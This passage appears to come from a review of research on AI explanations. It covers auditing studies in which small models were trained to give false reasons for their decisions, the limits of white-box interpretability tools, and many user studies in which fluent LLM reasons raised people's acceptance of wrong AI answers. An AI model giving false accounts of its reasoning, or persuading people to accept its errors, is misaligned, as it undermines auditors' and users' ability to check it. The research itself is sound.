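An auditor can also ask the model to explain itself, but the answer may be false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much a false reason matters. They trained 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten named fields. Each model followed a secret rule that used one to four of the fields. Some models gave accurate reasons for their decisions, some gave reasons that named entirely different fields, and some were not trained to give reasons.

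The auditor was again an AI system. One language model was given ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of a tool, and wrote a rule. A second language model used that rule to predict the model's other decisions. This is a simulation test, but an auditor enforcing a ban on using race also has to find out which fields the model uses. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

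| Information besides the ten decisions | Models without reasons | Models with accurate reasons | Models with false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Accurate reasons raised the score by almost nine points, more than any white-box tool did. False reasons lowered it by about two points, which is within the margin of error. But they did affect the auditor's rules, which mentioned fields from the false reasons more often than expected by chance (21.8% versus 15.2%). The drop in accuracy was probably small because the auditor could compare each reason with ten real decisions, which someone with only the explanation cannot do.

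The best white-box tool was relevance patching, a feature attribution method, which helped by about four to six points with all three types of model. A simpler attribution method based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each field, helped by about three points. The other white-box tools, including the sparse autoencoder, gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason in the scores each method gave the fields. Whether a field was part of the secret rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% for the methods not based on attribution. Scores from several of those methods depended mostly on which field was being scored. An auditor could use such a tool to learn that the model had read the applicant's race, but not whether race affected the decision.

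They also prove a limit on what a white-box tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the decisions already seen, V the model's stated reason and W the tool's output. Acc* is the highest accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, and I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has the rest:

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

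If the model's stated reason already reveals its rule, I is zero and the tool adds nothing. A study that compares a white-box tool with an auditor who never asked the model for its reason may therefore credit the tool with information the auditor could have got by asking. This is the same mistake as comparing explained advice with no advice.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In all of these tests on language models, researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour that arose by itself, mostly in real users' conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The names "max" and "min" in the code caused most of these mistakes, since the model made only one in 30 attempts after the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b".

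The researchers turned such experiments into claims about what would happen if someone edited the prompt. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. An AI agent read the conversation and the claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes internal activity in words.

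None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. This held when the researchers used three different language models as the agent, and when they let the agent use the tools more often. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, every confidence interval for the improvement included zero. The tools changed some predictions, but helpful and misleading outputs cancelled each other out.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is easier to find because it leaves unusual traces. If a model has a secret word, that word may appear in its internal activity even when nobody has mentioned it. When a variable name misleads a model, the name is already in the prompt, so seeing it in the internal activity reveals little. The auditor needs to know that the name caused the error. Descriptions from the tool that puts internal activity into words included such a connection for only 0.6% of the true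 claims.

An auditor who can run the model can test these claims by editing the prompt, without a white-box tool. The researchers chose such cases because they needed answers they could check. White-box tools would be more useful for questions that prompt edits can't answer, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Their failure on simpler questions is a reason to be cautious about using them here, but it doesn't prove they would fail.

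The same study trained models to explain their own behaviour in words. To test the explanations, the researchers gave them to other language models, which had to predict the effects of editing the prompt. Weaker models predicted better with the explanations, but stronger ones predicted worse, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

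## Making decisions with AI advice

An early success for explanations came from a study of fake hotel reviews. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked online workers to tell genuine reviews from invented ones, a discovery task. Without help, they did barely better than guessing, and seeing highlighted words without the AI's answer helped only slightly. Seeing the answer alone raised accuracy to about 62%, and adding highlights raised it another ten percentage points, according to Guo and colleagues' reanalysis.

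Both groups in that last comparison saw the AI's answer, so the gain does not come from seeing the answer. Bansal and colleagues made nearly the same comparison with beer reviews and found no benefit. Judging those reviews is an emulation task, since anyone can tell praise from complaint.

Random highlights produced seven points of the ten-point gain on hotel reviews, and telling workers that the AI was very accurate helped about as much as explaining its answers. The workers therefore probably followed the AI more often without getting better at judging it. Whether that helps depends on how much better the AI is than they are.

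### When following the AI more often raises accuracy

Suppose a person is right on a yes/no task with probability a, the AI is right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on a share p + a − 2ap of the cases. If an explanation makes the person give way to the AI on an extra share e of all cases, regardless of which of them is right, accuracy changes by

e(p − a) / (p + a − 2ap)

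The numerator includes how much more accurate the AI is than the person. If they are equally accurate, a person who agrees with the AI more often gains as many right answers as they lose. The last column shows the result when the person agrees with the AI in ten more cases per 100.

| Task | Type | People alone | AI alone | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | Discovery | 51% | 87% | 7.3 points |
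| Reoffending (Alufaisan and colleagues) | Discovery | 64% | 69% | 1.2 points |
| Beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | Emulation | about 84% | 84% | 0 points |

About 14 extra agreements per 100 cases would produce the ten-point gain on hotel reviews. The same change in behaviour would not have improved accuracy on the beer reviews, so the results do not conflict. Bansal and colleagues deliberately matched the AI's accuracy to people's, because complementary performance is hard to achieve when one is far more accurate than the other. Their participants achieved it, scoring 89% against the AI's 84%, but they also achieved it without explanations.

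The gain from 62% to 72% on hotel reviews is consistent with the prior-knowledge account, although the account seems at first to predict the opposite pattern, with highlights helping on beer reviews, where people can judge the reasons, and failing on hotel reviews. Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues limits what people can achieve, but the workers could have scored 87% by copying every answer, so the gain is well within that limit and does not show that anyone learned to recognise the AI's errors.

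A follow-up on the same task gives stronger evidence of learning. In *Why is "Chicago" Deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) gave people a tutorial before they started, using either guidelines from research papers or explained examples. The tutorials improved accuracy even when people then worked without the AI, so the gain cannot have come from agreeing with it. Tutorials and explanations based on a simple model also helped more than those based on a more accurate neural network.

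Explanations do not always make people agree with a model more often. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020), Carton, Mei and Resnick had people judge whether most readers would consider a comment toxic, with advice from an unreliable model. This is close to an emulation task, although the right answer is a majority opinion rather than a fact. Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or agreement with the model, but they reduced the effort of the task. People who saw them also wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments and missed more toxic ones, so a study that scored only false accusations would have reported a benefit.

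### Rules that did not change how often people followed the AI

Alufaisan and colleagues also found that the rules did not change how often people followed the AI (p = 0.62) on the income and reoffending tasks, which are both discovery tasks. On both tasks, people followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

On the reoffending task, the AI was only about five points more accurate than people, so even if people had agreed with it much more often, the effect on their accuracy would have been hard to detect. The income task left more room for improvement, because people who saw the AI's answers were still about 14 points less accurate than the AI. Explanations could have helped there just by making people defer to the AI more often, as the highlights probably did with hotel reviews.

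Feedback may explain part of this difference. Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, so people without explanations could also learn how good the AI was. If highlights mainly signal that the AI is competent, they add little for someone who has already seen its record. No experiment has tested this by giving feedback to only half of the participants.

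Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help were more accurate than the AI on the cases they saw. Each person saw a random selection of cases, so the AI's accuracy varied a little between people. On the reoffending task, ten of the 50 people who saw only the AI's answer outscored the AI, compared with three of the 50 who also saw the rule. An exact test of these counts gives p ≈ 0.07, which is weak evidence that the rules did harm.

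### Heatmaps and the demands of image tasks

Studies of image classification make it possible to compare different tasks that use the same kind of explanation. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps from 52 publications and sorted them by whether the task directs attention to the AI or to the image. In AI-focused tasks, people predict the AI's output or look for its biases, while in image-focused tasks they decide what the image shows, usually with the AI's answer as advice.

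Heatmaps helped less often in image-focused tasks than in AI-focused ones. In AI-focused tasks, the benefit was usually limited to images the AI had misclassified, while in image-focused tasks it was usually limited to images the AI had classified correctly. The choice of heatmap method made surprisingly little difference.

The first half of this pattern probably arises because people who recognise the image can already predict a classifier's right answers. The second half seems to reflect people agreeing with the AI more often, which raises accuracy only when the AI is right. But a heatmap can also help when the AI is right by pointing to a small detail that a person might have missed, such as a hairline fracture.

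In the manufacturing experiment, heatmaps greatly reduced experts' errors compared with a control group that also saw the AI's answers. The choice of control group therefore doesn't explain why this result differs from the null results. One possible reason is that a heatmap can show an inspector where a suspected defect is, and the inspector can then confirm or dismiss it by looking. Highlighted words in a hotel review don't give the reader anything comparable to check.

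Müller also found that results depended heavily on what researchers compared heatmaps with. The review set no minimum standard for sample size or statistical testing, so its comparisons between types of task are more informative than its overall count of successes and failures.

### Reasons written by language models

Most people who get explanations from AI now get them as text. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared text explanations with older kinds. They asked 623 laypeople to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, along with an image classifier's answer and confidence for each. The classifier was right on ten of the 12. Some people also saw a heatmap, similar images or a reason written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

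People were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of display.

| Shown with the answer and confidence | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reason | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each row of the table shows a larger gain when the AI is right and a larger loss when it is wrong than the row above. The gap between right and wrong cases was significantly wider with written reasons than with the answer alone (p = 0.035). In a yes/no task, these changes mean that people agreed with the AI on about five more photographs per 100.

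Overall, the written reason added 2.9 points to the benefit of the answer alone. If the published intervals for the two groups are independent, the interval for this difference runs from about −0.6 to 6.4, so the true difference could be zero. By the formula above, five extra agreements made without regard to who was right would add about two points. Most of the 2.9 points could therefore have occurred without people getting better at spotting the AI's errors.

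Whether a written reason helps or hurts overall depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with showing the answer alone, adding the reason raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, so the gains and losses cancel out if the AI is right about 58% of the time. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, the reason would raise their average accuracy by about four points. An evaluation based on average accuracy would then look better, even though people would be just as likely to accept each remaining error.

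GPT-4V wrote reasons to support the classifier's answers, whether they were right or wrong. It rarely invented features, but it often cited ambiguous ones. When the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, for example, GPT-4V noted that the mole's two halves did not match. Three dermatologists rated the explanations. Even where they rated the quality as low, written reasons for correct answers raised accuracy about 12 points more than heatmaps did. Laypeople seem to have responded more to the presence of a reason than to its quality.

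Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the reasons were. In two discovery tasks, GPT-4o predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. It wrote a neutral, a persuasive and a very persuasive reason for each prediction. The researchers used only cases in which it made the same prediction all three times, so the groups read different reasons but got the same advice. GPT-4o's accuracy was between 67% and 76%, depending on the task and the wording of the instructions.

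The 320 participants did not differ significantly in accuracy between the four conditions (p = 0.44). They followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral reason than when it gave the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and the increase with a mildly persuasive reason was just short of significance. Agreement tapered off with the most persuasive reasons, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that stronger persuasion would increase agreement further and reduce accuracy.

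An unplanned analysis suggests that more agreement with the AI did not raise accuracy because much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. The text appeared word by word, and people could answer only once it was complete. This delay resembles the cognitive forcing that reduced overreliance in earlier work, but people still accepted wrong answers here.

The experiment found no significant effect on accuracy, but it may have been too small to detect a modest one. With 80 people per condition, it had 80% power only for differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more. It also had no group working without AI advice, so we don't know how accurate people are alone and can't calculate how much agreeing with the AI more often should have helped them.

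### Reasons given to professionals

The participants in these experiments had nothing at stake beyond a small payment. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied a real selection process. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, needed to screen 48 proposals for a challenge on health equity. Of the 228 screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and 156 were students or recent graduates. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: alone, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with its recommendations and written reasons.

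Screeners agreed with GPT-4 on 54% of decisions when they could not see its recommendation, 73% when they could, and 75% when they also saw its reasons. The reasons had a larger effect when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on subjective grounds, meaning opinion rather than measurable facts. Screeners working alone passed 76% of these proposals. Seeing the recommendation lowered the pass rate by 20 percentage points, and seeing it with a reason lowered the rate by 32 (p = 0.006 for the difference). When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds, adding a reason made no significant difference.

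The effort account could explain this contrast. Screeners can check a factual claim against the application, but no document settles whether a proposal is promising enough, so they are less likely to challenge a confident paragraph about it. In the group given reasons, screeners who clicked more on the application were more likely to overrule factual rejections. This is only a correlation, and screeners who already disagreed with a rejection may have searched for evidence to support their view.

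More agreement is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both forms of AI advice improved screening compared with no advice, and that written reasons were no better than bare recommendations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. The reasons led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The two versions differ on whether explained advice beats no advice, but explanations did not improve on the recommendation alone in either.

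An experiment with radiologists seems to contradict this. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The last column gives each AI group's gain in accuracy over the group without AI, in percentage points.

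| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Five possible diagnoses, with reasons | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists were 7.2 points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with the standard answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. But GPT-4 also diagnosed one more of the 20 patients correctly when it reasoned step by step, so a radiologist who copied every diagnosis would have gained five points without reading the reasoning. Across the three formats, the radiologists' gains rank in the same order as GPT-4's accuracy.

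The standard answer averaged 63 words and sometimes gave brief reasons, so the experiment mainly compared long reasons with short ones. When the researchers adjusted for how long the radiologists took and for the length of the texts, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the standard answer shrank to about 2.5 points. A stricter test would attach the reasoning to the same diagnoses in every group, as Marusich and colleagues did with their predictions.

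LIME leaves the classifier's answer unchanged, but a language model that writes out its reasons first may reach a different answer. This problem is specific to language models. The combined effect of the changed answer and the explanation may be what matters to a hospital choosing a system, but it doesn't show whether the explanation helped the doctor.

In a second study, Xu and colleagues kept the advice constant and asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases without a list of options. The AI was right on about 79% of cases. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help and about a third of the time with AI help. They must have rejected or overlooked much correct advice, so underreliance reduced their accuracy more than overreliance did.

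A persuasive reason could have helped a lot in these conditions. But DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and by 17.7 with a written reason. The difference was not significant. If both estimates are about equally precise, the interval for the written reason's advantage over the bare prediction runs from roughly −21 to 5 points, so the study rules out a large advantage but not a moderate one. DHInsights also reports that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had written reasons, which could help them decide when to ask for a second opinion.

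### Whether fluent reasons behave like feature attributions

When both groups saw the same AI answers, neither written reasons nor feature attributions improved average accuracy much beyond the advice alone. The two differ more in how strongly they persuade people. In the melanoma experiment, heatmaps barely changed how often laypeople followed the AI, while written reasons increased it more than any other display.

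A comparison across two studies from overlapping research teams gives a similar result. On income predictions and a second task, neutral written reasons made people follow the AI more often, but rules did not. This comparison is less controlled because the two studies recruited people on different websites and used different AI systems.

Written explanations do not always affect whether people follow an AI's advice. Marusich and colleagues describe work by Martens and colleagues (2025), who had a language model turn SHAP's feature scores into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores in 93% of cases and understood the model's reasoning better, but the stories did not change whether users' decisions agreed with the AI's. These decisions were subjective. Written reasons did influence rejections at MIT Solve, which were also subjective, so subjectivity alone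 does not determine whether written reasons influence decisions.

The content of the text may matter more than its fluency. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Supporting details made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contained contradictions.

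Sources and contradictions both give the reader something to check. A source can help the reader verify the advice, as Fok and Weld describe, and a contradiction shows even someone who knows nothing about the subject that at least one statement must be false. A heatmap has no equivalent of a contradiction. Written reasons could therefore support better decisions than feature attributions, but only if readers can see these signs. If a model wrote more consistently without becoming more accurate, laypeople would lose one of the few clues they can use.

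## Experiments that vary or measure prior knowledge

For most of the experiments above, readers have to use the type of task or the participants' jobs to guess what participants already knew. A few researchers have controlled or measured prior knowledge. Chen and colleagues, whose theory makes this knowledge decisive, did both in an experiment on guessing incomes.

### Hiding what the features mean

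Chen and colleagues recruited 242 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant saw eight invented profiles and judged whether the person described earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed only education and age, and appeared with an AI's prediction and an explanation that named the more important feature. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B" and the values with numbers such as 0.85, so that they could not judge whether a feature was relevant.

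The other 136 saw the real names and first answered questions about their beliefs. Of these, 70 believed that education indicates income better than age does and that income rises with both. Every profile combined a master's degree with an age of 23 to 26, or a middle-school education with an age of 46 to 49. People with these beliefs would expect the young graduate to earn more than $50,000 and the older person to earn less. The researchers invented predictions and explanations that fitted or contradicted these expectations. The table shows the four versions for the young graduate, but its rates also include the matching versions for the older person.

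| AI's prediction for the young graduate | Feature named in the explanation | Agreement with the AI among the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | Education | 90.71% |
| Above $50,000 | Age | 83.57% |
| Below $50,000 | Age | 25.00% |
| Below $50,000 | Education | 22.14% |

The first two rows have the same prediction, so the 7-point difference is the effect of the explanation (p = 0.017). It came mainly from the young graduates. When the explanation named age instead of education, the number of participants who agreed that the graduate earned more than $50,000 fell from 60 of 70 to 52. For the older person, it fell only from 67 to 65. Perhaps the word "age" reminded people that 25-year-olds tend to earn less, which fits the idea that an explanation can bring a relevant belief to mind.

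In the last two rows, the prediction contradicts what people expected. An explanation that names age is sensible, because a 25-year-old has had little time to advance, while one that names education makes no sense. Yet the sensible explanation raised agreement by only 3 points. Agreement changed by more than 60 points depending on whether the prediction matched what people expected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this large difference could arise even if people ignored the explanations.

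The experiment's main result is that people who could not see the names agreed with the AI more often (70.64%) than people who could (54.32%, p < 0.001). Chen and colleagues conclude that people without intuitions tend to rely on the AI. But the researchers' choice of cases largely determined the 54.32% figure. Half of the predictions contradicted the assumed beliefs, and the four rates in the table average 55.4%. If three quarters of the predictions had matched those beliefs, the same four rates would have produced agreement of about 71%, and the difference between the groups would have disappeared. With a real model that mostly predicts what people expect, those who understand the features might well agree with it more often than those who don't.

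The figure for the group without names is also uncertain. In an appendix, the group's agreement is between 39% and 49% on every type of case and averages 45%, which would reverse the result. Chen and colleagues do not explain why the appendix differs from the text. The figure in the text is more likely to be right, because it corresponds to exactly 599 of the group's 848 answers, whereas none of the eight percentages in the appendix corresponds to a whole number of the 106 participants.

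The groups differed in more than knowledge. Only the group that didn't see the feature names read that a neural network had combined age, education and many other factors into features A and B. These participants could reasonably infer that the features contained information they had no basis to dispute. The group that saw the names had just answered questions about education and age, which may have made them apply their beliefs more.

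The experiment is good evidence that beliefs affect whether people agree with an AI, but weaker evidence that an explanation can activate those beliefs, because every participant saw explanations. The profiles were also invented and had no true incomes, so the researchers could not measure accuracy. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people who know more decide better because of explanations.

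### A familiar task and an unfamiliar one

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four groups that saw different kinds of AI explanation with a control group that saw none. In the main experiments, 782 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 predicted whether spruce and fir were the main trees in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of people reported knowing more about the first task. Each participant in the main experiments judged 32 cases, first alone and then with the AI's prediction. Each explanation group also saw one of the following: the importance of the features, each feature's contribution to the prediction, similar cases or counterfactuals.

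*Are Explanations Helpful?* tested whether each explanation helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it when it was right but not when it was wrong. On the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these. On the reoffending task, feature contributions did more of them than the other explanations, while counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the AI appropriately. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a 2022 extension with three experiments, found that the advantage of feature contributions on the familiar task also held for a more complex model.

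The prior-knowledge account predicts this pattern, and the two papers are its best support among experiments on decisions. But "familiar" here means only that people felt they knew more. Predicting reoffending is a discovery task, and participants in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment often got it wrong. Most people have opinions about why defendants reoffend but not about what grows at a given altitude, and even a wrong opinion lets them react to an explanation.

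The two tasks also differ in their features, their difficulty and probably in how interesting people find them. With only one familiar and one unfamiliar task, any of these differences could explain the results. Chance could also produce a difference between the tasks at these sample sizes. If each experiment divided its participants equally, there were about 156 people per group for reoffending and 112 for forests. If an explanation improved some score by 0.3 standard deviations on both tasks, the reoffending experiment would have a 75% chance of detecting the improvement and the forest experiment a 61% chance. Researchers would then find a significant benefit on the familiar task alone in about three out of ten attempts. Wang and Yin tested several explanations and several aims, so luck is less likely to have produced the whole pattern, though it could have produced parts of it.

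### Three ways of overruling the AI

Neither experiment shows how people use their knowledge when they read an explanation. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) studied this by asking 26 people to think aloud. Half guessed incomes from census records, and half guessed professions from short biographies. After five practice cases, each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases the explanation was LIME's feature scores, and for the other eight it was the two most similar cases from the training data, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

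Participants overruled the AI for three reasons. Some had a strong opinion about the answer. One dismissed a prediction of low income because they knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot. Others objected to a feature in the explanation, for instance because the AI gave too little weight to age. The theory of Chen, Feng and colleagues describes this second reason. Others drew on a sense of when AI systems are unreliable, and became suspicious when the AI had misclassified the similar cases or, less often, when some feature scores supported the prediction and others opposed it.

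The researchers deliberately included many errors, so the AI was right on only ten of each participant's 16 cases.

| Share of correct answers | Incomes | Professions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| People with the AI and LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with the AI and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With similar cases, people did better than they or the AI did alone. The improvement over working alone was significant for professions (p = 0.04) and nearly significant for incomes (p = 0.07). LIME did not significantly improve performance on either task. Chen, Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to intuition. They think similar cases let people form an opinion first and notice features they had not considered, whereas highlights and scores interrupt that process.

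Their own data suggest a simpler reason. When the AI was wrong, most of the participants' correct answers came after a visible warning that required no knowledge of incomes or professions, which was that the AI had also misclassified both of the similar cases. This happened on 23 occasions, and the AI was wrong about the case at hand every time. Participants gave the right answer on 20 of those occasions, but on only 14 of the other 55 when the AI was wrong.

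On the income task, a person without any knowledge who followed the AI except when it had misclassified both similar cases would have been right on 78 of 104 cases, or 75%, which is better than the participants did. This is consistent with Theorem 2 of Chen, Feng and colleagues, because the display included true answers. In ordinary use, where the AI errs less often, two misclassified similar cases would probably be a less reliable sign that the AI is wrong.

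The same point helps explain why explanations that showed similar cases did not outperform feature-based ones in Wang and Yin's experiments. According to Chen, Liao and colleagues, Wang and Yin selected only examples that the AI had classified correctly, so participants could compare the cases but could not see the AI fail.

### Knowledge that people had and did not use

Participants in the think-aloud study judged every case alone before seeing the AI's answer. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in 18 of 31 cases with LIME explanations and in 14 of 38 with explanations that showed similar cases. No group saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so participants might have switched as often without one.

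Participants' comments partly explain why they gave up right answers after seeing LIME. In the income task, most of those who did so said they had no strong opinion. In the profession task, participants in four of ten such cases accepted the prediction even though they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless. They judged the relevance of the features, as the prior-knowledge account predicts, but doing so did not help them, apparently because rejecting the explanation left them without a better answer.

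Disagreeing with an explanation also led participants to some wrong answers. With LIME explanations, they overturned six of 95 predictions on which both they and the AI had been right, mainly because they objected to a detail such as the exact weight of a feature. When the explanations were similar cases, they overturned none of 88 such predictions. Six is a small number, but it illustrates how a defensible opinion about one feature can lead people to a wrong answer.

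Chen, Liao and colleagues suggest that similar cases are especially useful to people who know little. The five participants who scored lowest when working alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5%, but this gain of about 9 points is no larger than the average gain of 10 or 11. It may also overstate the benefit, because people selected for a low score tend to do better on a second test whatever they see. With only 16 cases, luck by itself gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 12 points.

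A more promising idea in the study is that explanations help more when a person's knowledge differs more from the AI's. Someone who relies on the same cues as the AI will make the same mistakes, and an explanation that reveals those cues will look right to them. Participants whose unaided answers had agreed more with the AI's later tended to score lower with LIME (correlations of −0.34 for incomes and −0.41 for professions). With 13 people per task, correlations of this size could easily be chance. But the idea would explain why an expert might gain nothing from explanations of a model that had learned from experts' decisions.

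### Explanations that change beliefs

Prior knowledge can also change during an experiment. Bauer and colleagues (2023) studied laypeople in an investment game and property professionals who estimated apartment prices. Feature attributions changed how both groups weighed information and what they believed about the task. People revised their beliefs more readily when an explanation confirmed what they already thought, so misconceptions could persist and even grow. The changes also affected related decisions.

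These findings complicate the claim that explanations are at best harmless to people with wrong beliefs. Someone who overestimates the importance of a balcony may learn nothing from an attribution that gives it a small weight, then take a large weight as proof that they were right. After many cases, they will be more confident but no better informed, even if every attribution was accurate. In the income experiment, Chen, Feng and colleagues asked participants again at the end which feature mattered more, but their analysis of agreement uses only the beliefs people held at the start. Seeing eight explanations could already have shifted some of those beliefs.

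Designers can try to use this process to correct mistakes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes a system that predicts which option a person would choose and then explains why the AI chose another. In the experiment, 628 people recommended exercises. For example, if a participant would probably suggest running for someone with a bad knee and the AI chose swimming, the explanation compares the two. An ordinary explanation gives only the reasons for swimming.

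People who saw explanations aimed at their probable answer improved their own skill at the task more than people who saw ordinary explanations, and the two groups were about equally accurate with the AI's help. This supports the idea that an explanation can teach more if its designer knows what the reader is likely to get wrong, a part of the prior-knowledge account that the theorems do not cover. It is also consistent with the tutorials on fake hotel reviews, after which people did better on their own. The benefit would not show up in a study that tests accuracy only while the AI is present.

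Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach in *Selective Explanations* and showed only the parts of an explanation that people would consider relevant. Participants judged relevance themselves in one study, and a panel of similar users judged it in another. Selection reduced overreliance and improved decisions, but some of the benefit seemed to come simply from letting participants give their opinions. Researchers who measure prior knowledge therefore need a group that sees explanations without first answering questions about its beliefs.

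### Experts and novices

Comparing professionals with laypeople avoids the questionnaire, but the two groups differ in much besides knowledge. Professionals are more confident in their own judgement, have more practice with the material and often have more at stake. They may read a case faster, so checking takes them less effort, and the effort account therefore also predicts that they will catch more errors.

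The most consistent finding is that experts rely on AI less than novices do. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and novices from Prolific judged whether a tutor had praised a student appropriately, and the novices relied on the AI more. Chen, Liao and colleagues report that Cheng and Chouldechova found a similar difference in child welfare, where less experienced workers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely and senior workers did more screening of their own.

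Relying less on AI can lose as many correct answers as it gains, so experts' lower reliance does not by itself show that knowledge helps people use AI well. In the tutoring study, the AI was right 80% of the time, and in most conditions people with its help did worse than that. Experts with AI did not outperform both the AI alone and experts alone. Suppose an expert working alone is right 75% of the time and a novice 55%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When they disagree with the AI, the expert gives way half of the time and the novice 90% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Both would then be right 77.5% of the time.

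| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 60.0% | 44.0% |
| AI right, and the person gives way | 10.0% | 32.4% |
| Person right, and does not give way | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Correct decisions | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The expert and the novice end up with the same accuracy, and both would have done better by copying the AI. The expert's overconfidence cancels out the benefit of their extra knowledge. The calculation doesn't include explanations, so experts and novices could differ in how much they rely on the AI even if both groups ignore its explanations.

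Experience can also bring a different kind of knowledge, about how a system's data is produced. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared retired police officers with lay users of an AI for predictive policing, which forecasts crime to guide patrols. Participants saw explanations as text, images or both. Judging by the quotation in the title, some people objected to the system as a whole. An officer who knows how crime records are produced may distrust every forecast based on them, and an explanation of one forecast cannot resolve that doubt. A researcher who records only that this officer is knowledgeable will misread the result.

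Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) had trivia experts and novices play a quiz game with a computer as their teammate. Skilled players know more facts, but they also have long practice in judging how sure they are before they answer. Any benefit for experts could come from either.

Measuring knowledge separately for each case reduces these problems, because the same person knows about some cases but not others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) asked people how familiar they were with each claim that an AI assessed. The table gives average agreement with the AI.

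| Explanation | Some knowledge of the claim | No knowledge of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 55.3 | 59.2 |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 50.8 | 52.6 |

People relied more on their own knowledge when they had some (p < 0.001). But familiarity with a claim did not significantly change how much they agreed with the AI or how they judged the explanations. Agreement was slightly lower for familiar claims in all three conditions, including the one without explanations, so there is no sign that knowledge changed the effect of the explanations.

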